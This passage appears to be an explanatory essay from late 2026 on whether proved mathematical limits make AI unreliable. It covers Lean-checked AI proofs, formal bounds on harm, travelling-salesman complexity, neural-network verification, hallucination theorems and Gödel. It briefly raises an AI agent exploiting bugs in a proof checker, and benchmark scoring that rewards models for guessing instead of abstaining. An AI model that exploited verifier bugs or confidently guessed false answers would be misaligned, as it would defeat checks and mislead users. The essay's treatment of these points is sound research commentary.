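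They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less. The paper and the Lean version also differ in both the formula and the argument for a bound on pressure.

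Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, because the Lean check does not verify that lemma as written.

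Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. Like the theorems in the previous section, this claimed limit applies to a method that must work for all texts. The writer of a particular paper can remove an ambiguity by rewriting the sentence, so the limit is avoidable when the writer is available and willing.

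### Who checks the checker

DeMillo and Lipton's second point, regress, is that Lean is itself software. In 2026 AI tools helped people find bugs in Lean, and DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker, also missed the error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

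Breitner, who works on Lean, responded in *Riemann con leche* (2026), which describes how he built con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. A verified checker leaves much less to take on trust, but we still have to trust the set theory its proof relies on and the ordinary hardware it runs on.

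A harder test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof.

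The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two verified ones, con-leche and con-ron. The checkers all worked on an exported copy that could not run malicious code hidden in the original files.

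This is strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, and better evidence than a referee could provide by reading the proof. Official acceptance will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two more years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

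His position illustrates DeMillo and Lipton's third point, utility. They argue that a proof nobody can read is nearly worthless even if it is correct, because mathematicians value proofs for the ideas they can take from them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also want proofs that people can understand and share. This is a serious objection to how AI companies publish mathematics, but it has less force for reliability, because a passenger's safety doesn't depend on whether she can follow the proof of the flight software. Engineers who change the system, however, need to understand enough of the proof to know which assumptions they must not break.

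### AI with a proved bound on harm

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Under their proposal, often called guaranteed safe AI, developers would prove that the probability of harm stays below a stated bound. Such a proof needs a specification of harm and a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world.

A proved bound on the chance of harm holds only if the specification and the model used in the proof are both right. Let b be that bound, and q the chance that either is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm is then at most b + q. If b is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the sum is about 1%. A better proof that lowers b to one in a billion still leaves the sum at about 1%. No proof within the model can establish q, so developers have to estimate it from tests and experience.

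Developers can reduce q by choosing a model that allows more behaviours than can really occur, much as Astrée does when it analyses flight software. The proof of the refund cap covers any message a customer might write, so an unexpected one can't invalidate it. The same approach works for other harms that a simple barrier can block, such as a payment above a limit or a write to a protected disk.

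It works poorly for harm that depends on how people respond. Suppose a company wants to prove that an AI system's medical advice will rarely injure anyone. If the model places no limits on what patients do after reading the advice, some of them will injure themselves whatever the advice was, and no useful bound follows. If the model predicts what patients will do, q includes every way that prediction could be wrong. There is no established way to show that q is small for such a system, though nobody has shown that a small q is impossible.

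## Finding a solution within a limited computing budget

Even with a correct specification and a decidable question, the computation may take too long. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. Suppose an airline's inspector has to visit 30 airports, including her own. The number of routes is finite, so a program that measures them all will find the shortest, but it could take longer than her lifetime to finish.

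### The shortest route through thirty cities

In October 2026 the news agency RBC-Ukraine used this problem to argue that AI can never be completely safe. Its headline, which begins *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), claims that scientists have proved safe AI impossible. The article names two barriers, Rice's theorem and the time it takes to try every route, and attributes both to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*.

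The article gives no author, title or date for this study. Rice published his theorem in the same journal in 1953, so the study is probably his paper. If so, it can't be a finding about AI, because Rice's paper deals with sets that a program can list and was published before the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1955.

The article's arithmetic is correct for the method it describes. Thirty cities have 30! = 30 × 29 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 2.65 × 10³². A computer that tries a billion orders a second would need 8.4 quadrillion years to try them all, about 600,000 times the age of the universe. Twenty cities would take 77 years. But a round trip has no first city and is equally long in both directions, so this count includes each 30-city trip 60 times. Without the repeats, 30 cities would take 140 trillion years and 20 cities less than two years.

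Nobody needs to try every route, however. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method in 1962. Once the inspector has visited some of the airports, the best way to finish depends on which ones she has visited and where she is now, but not on the order in which she visited them. A program can therefore keep only the shortest path for each combination of visited airports and current airport. Let L(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every airport in the set S and ends at airport j in S. Let d(k, j) be the distance from k to j. If S contains more than one airport, then

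L(S, j) = the smallest value of L(S without j, k) + d(k, j), over every other airport k in S

The program works from small sets to large ones and finally adds the flight home. With n cities there are at most 2ⁿ sets, n end points for each set and n candidates for k, so the program takes at most about n²2ⁿ steps. For 30 cities that is roughly 10¹² steps, or 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. RBC-Ukraine mentions that Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, would cut its estimate of 8.4 quadrillion years to six months, which is still longer than the Held–Karp method takes on an ordinary computer.

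The number of steps still grows exponentially. At the same speed, 40 cities take 20 days, 50 take about 90 years and 60 take about 130,000 years. Other methods can solve much larger problems. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that it was the shortest. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

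Their program relies on lower bounds on route length. For example, every city on a round trip has two connections, so if we add up the two shortest connections at every city and halve the total, no round trip can be shorter than the result. The program uses much tighter bounds of this kind in a method called branch and bound. It splits the routes into groups and, if the bound for a group is longer than a route it has already found, discards the whole group without examining its routes.

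RBC-Ukraine applies its argument to AI by pointing out that six safety settings with ten options each have a million combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would finish in a millisecond, and one that takes a second for each would finish in 12 days. Twenty such settings would have 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check separately, but a single proof may cover them all, as with the refund cap.

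### P, NP and the worst case

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer, and NP is the class of those for which every "yes" has evidence that such an algorithm can check. "Is there a round trip of at most 10,000 kilometres?" is in NP because the trip itself is the evidence, and checking its length takes about 30 additions. No one knows of evidence for a "no" that is always quick to check.

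A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. The question about 10,000 kilometres is NP-complete, and finding the shortest route is NP-hard.

Nobody has proved that the complexity classes P and NP are different. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described the question as still open on 28 November and reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest route for every list of cities. That would not show whether a particular list is hard, or how long it takes to find the shortest route through 30 cities.

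It also leaves room for approximation. When a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a polynomial-time algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Delivery companies usually do better, and RBC-Ukraine reports that they take seconds to plan routes within a few per cent of the best. Not every problem has such a guarantee. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, even finding a route at most 100 times as long as the shortest is NP-hard. But according to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), computing already provides most of the good consequences of P = NP for many everyday problems.

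Sometimes engineers want a problem to be hard. The airline's program that caps refunds could digitally sign every payment it approves, so that the agent cannot forge an approval. This requires forgery to be hard for almost every key. NP-hardness would not be enough, because most keys could still be easy to break. Conversely, Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP might not provide an attack fast enough to use.

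Even a proved lower bound may be of little use for a system of realistic size. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a related conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products computed from a square table of numbers (ad + bc for a table with rows a, b and c, d). If the proofs are correct, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic also claims this in its paper for a formula that adds up one product for every round trip through n cities.

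Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations. If the constant were 1, the bound for a 30 × 30 table would be about 170 operations, fewer than the 900 numbers in the table. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, although Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof that P ≠ NP "is not far".

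### Verifying a neural network

A neural network often has far too many possible inputs to try one by one, but a verifier can use bounds here as well. Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output.

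The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either on or off. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can handle quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on–off patterns.

A small example shows how verifiers avoid most of them. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so adding their bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x is below 0, the first outputs 0, so y = −x ≤ 1. Together, the two cases prove the bound for every input in the range. In the worst case, every further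 ReLU doubles the number of cases, so the computing time depends on how many ReLUs the verifier has to split before its bounds are tight enough.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what current verifiers attempt. The networks range in size from 100 to 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of the smaller ones, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, helps aircraft avoid collisions. Most of the questions are narrow. Many are about whether a slight change to an image's pixels can change its label, and others are about whether a controller keeps a simulated machine within safe limits. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions in the main part of the contest, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

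A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The contest's largest network is an image classifier. Kaulen trained six much smaller ones to be provably robust, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It timed out on 2,994, or about 5%. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and the tool proved for 66.0% that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool could prove only 60.3% robust and timed out on 14.3%.

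Developers also give up accuracy to get such proofs. Ordinary classifiers label over 95% of these images correctly, but when Kaulen trained the first type of network to withstand changes four times as large, it labeled only 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved it robust on 35.5%.

Current verifiers are far from being able to handle large language models, which are transformers and therefore harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. One group of questions in the contest covers two vision transformers, which process images and have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Two other groups that include vision transformers use networks with up to 68 million parameters but at most five inputs. A language model with 100 billion parameters is over a thousand times larger than any of these networks. This gap is empirical, and better tools or networks designed for verification could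 narrow it. NP-completeness does not prove that the gap will last, because it concerns the worst case.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that others can check. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so the network may behave differently in use when an input is very close to the limit.

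An airline can still benefit from verification by giving a critical task, such as scoring refund requests for signs of fraud, to a small network. The airline could then try to prove that asking for more money never lowers the score. The contest already includes this type of property for other networks.

### Learning from examples

Other researchers have applied complexity theory to training. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues presented what they called the Ingenia theorem, which they took to show that no one can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem that the theorem is about. A learner receives examples, each a situation s together with a behaviour, from a distribution D (a rule for how often each example occurs). It has to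 find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ is the subset acceptable in situation s, and n measures the size of the problem. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If a refund agent can approve or decline and only one of these is right, random choice succeeds half the time. The learner then needs to beat 50% by some margin ε(n), which can be very small but must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. It doesn't have to reach this margin every time it is trained.

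This demand seems very modest, so a proof that it is intractable looks alarming. The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which involves distinguishing data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. Complexity theorists already had strong evidence that this problem is intractable. A learner that met the demand could solve it by training on the data and testing whether the resulting program beats chance.

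Guerzhoy objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a learner must handle whatever data the problem supplies, whereas human behaviour produces data of a particular kind. Suppose each situation is an encrypted message and the right behaviour is to state the first bit of the original message. If the encryption is good, no learner without the key will be right more than 50% of the time. But people can't do this either, so the example has no bearing on whether a learner could learn to behave like them.

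The proof also uses no facts specific to people, so the same reasoning would make image labels unlearnable. But the classifiers in Kaulen's first pair reach 84% and 85% accuracy with ten labels, where random choice would reach 10%. The theorem therefore does not yet establish that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. To repair it, someone would need to define such behaviour exactly and show that its distribution is among the hard ones.

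The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996, also depends on which problems are included. It states that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

Suppose there are eight kinds of refund request, and the correct decision for each is to approve or to decline. That allows 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the correct decisions for seven kinds and has to predict the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, and one approves the eighth kind while the other declines it. Any prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the learner's average accuracy across the two rules is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

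The theorem is correct, but a real airline doesn't draw its fare rules at random from all the possible ones. A rule such as "refund everything cancelled within 24 hours" settles several kinds of request at once, so a learner that expects simple patterns will do better than chance. Nearly all possible rules have no pattern, just as nearly all possible files can't be compressed, and people would fail on them too. This limit is proved, but it can be avoided if the learner's expectations suit the problem. If the airline treats the eighth kind of request as an arbitrary exception, a perfect record on the other seven doesn't make the learner any more likely to get the eighth right.

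### What a language model can compute

A trained transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. So it may be unable to solve a problem in one pass if the problem needs a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit exact in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold circuit consists of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates stays the same length however long the input is.

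Under a widely held conjecture, such circuits cannot keep track of the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. The theorem is less restrictive for lists of realistic length, because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need ten such rounds and a million need twenty, while large language models have dozens of layers.

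A model can also write down intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can note the new order of the cups after every swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. It gains only a little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a number proportional to the length is enough for tasks like tracking the cups. With polynomially many steps, and a small change to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

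The limit on one pass is therefore proved, but intermediate steps can avoid it. The theorems about these steps show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. A later section covers the separate question of whether real models carry out many steps without a mistake, which researchers have studied with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models and agents built on them can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that such tasks have been done correctly. They base this on the computational complexity of running a language model. Their argument is sound for a single pass, since a model cannot do more arithmetic than the pass contains, but an agent makes many passes and can use other software.

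To find the shortest route through the inspector's 30 airports, a model that wrote out the Held–Karp method at one token per step and 100 tokens a second would need over 300 years. It could instead write a short program and run it, which would take 16 minutes. The model might make a mistake in the program, but the limit on its own computation would no longer prevent it from finding the shortest route.

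Tools also help the agent verify its answer. It can check the length of a route with 30 additions. Checking that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the route did, but the agent can run a second, independently written solver. If the list of airports is too long for that, the agent can report its best route together with a lower bound on the length of the shortest route. If the route is 10,300 kilometres and the bound is 10,000, the airline knows that further searching can save at most 300 kilometres.

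## Answering questions without false statements

An agent that plans a route can check the route's length, but customers also ask questions that calculation can't answer, such as whether an airport lounge opens on Sundays. Language models sometimes answer these with a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. Journalists and some researchers say that hallucination has been proved inevitable. This claim is based on several theorems that define errors differently.

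### A truth built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function that answers every question. A second function f, the ground truth, gives the only correct answer to each question. The model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from the one f gives.

They then use the diagonal method from the halting proof to construct an f that every model on a list gets wrong. They number the questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. They define f(sᵢ) as any answer that differs from those of models h₀ to hᵢ. If the first three models answer question s₂ with "4", "4" and "9", for example, f(s₂) could be "0". Each model hᵢ is therefore wrong about sᵢ and every later question. More training doesn't help, because the resulting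 model is already on the list. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, and so all current language models.

The theorem is correct, but this f has nothing to do with the world. Whether a lounge opens on Sundays does not depend on what a list of models would answer. Since f is itself computable, some program that is not on the list answers every question correctly. The definition also leaves no room for abstention, because "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f happens to give that answer. (A few real questions do refer to the model's own answer, and the next section deals with those.)

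Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which every computable model fails on the same ground truth. But they deny that this matters in practice, because even an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose customers ask question s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that errs on every question from s₂₀ onwards errs on infinitely many questions, but on fewer than one in a million of the questions it receives.

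Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough error-free data, one training method brings the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers and the mix of questions. The method memorises every training question with its answer and outputs nothing for any other question. This works because very long questions are rare, and with enough data nearly all the shorter ones will have come up. But the amount of data needed can be absurdly large, since 26 letters and a space can form over 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. No method can do much better without assumptions about the questions, for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

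Suzuki and colleagues use this memoriser, which nobody would build, only to show that when a model often errs, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. This seems right. Reliability is a probability, and the limit that Xu and colleagues proved is avoidable because their theorem sets no minimum probability of error.

### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a theorem that predicts a rate of error for calibrated models on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it was trained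 on. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text.

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove each statement in turn and look for the same person among the rest, we will find no match for those 20 million, or 20% of the time. We can therefore expect about 20% of new birthday statements from the same sources to be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

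The model can only guess those people's birthdays. Obituary writers know the dates, so their texts rarely contain "I don't know", and a model that imitates them will state a date too. Its guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false even if it has memorised all the other birthdays perfectly.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements are all about a million celebrities, then 20 million of the 21 million people appear only once. The model still errs about 20% of the time, because celebrities appear as often in its output as in its sources. Someone who asks it only about people missing from the data will get a false date nearly every time.

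Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that answer questions and whose training data includes some abstentions. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them whose question is answered only once, and E the number of wrong answers to each question. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

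where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With s = 0.2, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, this gives 18.0%. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

The theorem does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training data or follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent article titles, since real titles tend to appear in several places, or to get sums wrong. Models have made both kinds of error, so hallucinations must have other causes too.

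The framework also defines a fact in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact is whatever appears in the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. This makes little difference for birthdays, since a guessed date is nearly always false. But a refund agent that correctly worked out an amount no document mentions would also count as hallucinating.

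Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither helps. This system is badly calibrated as an imitator of human text, but an airline's agent doesn't need to imitate human text in general.

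### Recognising a valid answer

Kalai and colleagues also extend the argument from birthdays to errors of every kind. They compare generating statements with the task of classifying a given statement as valid or false. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. Half the statements in the classification test come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half are picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we accept a statement when the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Then

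error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The short proof uses the fact that the classifier's misclassification rate is the average of the share of false statements it accepts and the share of valid statements it rejects.

1. The model generates each accepted false statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The share of E that the classifier accepts is therefore no greater than the probability that the model generates an accepted false statement.
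2. Here δ is the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the training distribution and in the model's output. The share of valid statements that the classifier rejects is therefore at most δ more than the share of the model's own output that it rejects.
3. The rejected output consists of false statements, which are errors, and valid ones. The model generates each of these valid statements with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E|.

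Adding these up gives the bound. A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the true rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

So whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise also makes a calibrated model err. Sometimes the model has no information about the answer, as with the birthdays, and a better model could not work it out either. Other errors occur because the model is poor, and a better model can remove them. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted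 one.

### When to answer

Developers could teach models to abstain in the training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing always gives the better expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from that.

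They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with 80% confidence should answer because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, but one with 60% confidence should abstain because its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points.

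An airline can set the threshold from its own costs. If a correct answer saves €10 of staff time and a wrong one costs €30 in compensation, the penalty is three times the reward, so the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Suppose the agent receives 1,000 questions and is 98% sure of each of 700 answers and 50% sure of each of the other 300. If these confidences are accurate and it answers everything, it gets 836 right and 164 wrong. If it answers only when it is at least 75% sure, it gets 686 right and 14 wrong, and passes 300 questions to the staff. The error rate among its answers falls from 16.4% to 2%, but its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls from 100% to 70%. To avoid the remaining 14 errors, it would need better information or would have to abstain on every question.

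This requires a different kind of calibration from that in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. A model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right and still output "I don't know", even where human text would contain a date. The theorem's lower bound does not apply to such a model.

Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 show how much abstaining can reduce wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Per 100 questions, it gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Without penalties for errors, o4-mini would still score higher, by 24 points to 22. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the scores would be −201 and −56, so both models would have done better to abstain on every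 question. Only 46% of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were right, far below the 75% needed to break even with that penalty. SimpleQA is meant to be difficult and both models date from 2025, so these figures don't show how often the models of late 2026 err in ordinary use.

Telling a model to abstain does not always stop it from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Software can detect such inconsistency by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Letting an agent search for facts also reduces hallucinations, though a model that has learned to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing.

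The proved limit on reliability about arbitrary facts binds any calibrated model that does not abstain. Abstaining avoids the limit but leaves some questions unanswered, and how many depends on how well the model can identify the ones it would answer correctly.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* that for some image reconstruction problems, an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can produce it. A network is stable if a tiny change in its input changes its output only slightly.

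In these problems, someone has to recover an unknown list of numbers x, such as an image, from measurements y = Ax + e. The matrix A describes the measuring device and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, as in a fast magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, so many images fit the data. One standard method chooses the x that minimises

λ × (the sum of the absolute values in x) + (the distance between Ax and y)

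where λ is a fixed positive number. The theorem covers this method and two close variants. The training algorithm may request A and y to any precision, but never receives them exactly. For every whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of these problems in which:

- no training algorithm reliably achieves K correct digits, and adding randomness does not raise its chance of success above one half;
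- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but may need an unlimited amount of training data;
- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits from a small, fixed amount of data.

A simpler problem shows how an answer can exist but be impossible to compute. An airline wants to buy one unit of energy as cheaply as possible, and two fuels cost the same per litre. A laboratory can measure each fuel's energy content to any number of digits, but never exactly. If the first fuel contains more energy, the airline should buy only that one, and otherwise only the second. For any two fuels, there is a network that outputs the right purchase, since the answer can be stored in it. But if the two fuels are exactly equal, any program still has to decide after reading finitely many digits. It would make the same decision if the first or the second fuel were slightly better in a digit it had not read, and that decision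 can't be close to the right purchase in both cases.

The airline would hardly notice, because the wrong fuel costs almost the same. The difficulty matters when the answer has to be close to the exact solution. That may be the case for a scan, where two images that fit the measurements about equally well can show different things.

How serious the limit is also depends on K. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* presents an experiment in which two types of network learned from 8,000 samples. For problems built with K = 1, their errors were about 0.30 and 0.26. With K = 6, the errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, which few users would notice. Reducing the input error from one in a thousand to about one in a billion made almost no difference in either case.

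The University of Cambridge's press account makes broader claims than the theorem. It opens by contrasting people, who usually notice their mistakes, with AI systems, which do not, and says that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations". The theorem is about computing solutions to particular optimisation problems, not noticing mistakes. The account also says that no amount of data will produce the desired network. This is true for K digits, but the account omits that a small amount of data is enough for K − 2. It correctly reports that the result applies to certain problems and that algorithms can find good networks in specific cases. A later version on the university's mathematics pages softens "untrustworthy and easy to fool" to "not 100% reliable", but keeps the opening.

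The theorem applies to conventional software as well as to neural networks, and it does not give an error rate for a chatbot. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) contains a related result for classifiers. For many simple classification problems, training networks with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

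Image reconstruction methods can also hallucinate. Colbrook shows a brain scan from a 2020 competition in which a network added a blood vessel that wasn't there. One cause of instability is that two very different images can produce almost the same measurements. A method that reconstructs both correctly must change its output greatly in response to a tiny change in its input, so no method can be both accurate and stable on such a pair.

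Engineers can avoid this by choosing measurements that differ clearly from one plausible image to another. Colbrook and colleagues give a condition on A that ensures this for images with a simple structure, and prove that suitable MRI sampling meets it with high probability. Under this condition, their algorithm constructs stable networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how closely the image fits the assumed structure. The proved limit is therefore avoidable for such images, but researchers still have to find out which conditions are enough for other kinds of image and for most other reconstruction problems.

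## Trusting a system's reasoning about itself

An agent that abstains when unsure has to judge its answers one at a time. A stronger requirement is that a system show that its reasoning as a whole is sound, to reassure its users or before handing its work to a new version of itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself, and several researchers have tried to extend this limit to AI.

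### How Gödel's sentence works

Let F be a consistent formal system that includes elementary arithmetic. Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

1. Every statement is a string of symbols, so it can double as a number, just as a computer stores any text as one long binary number. A proof is a list of statements, so it has a number too.
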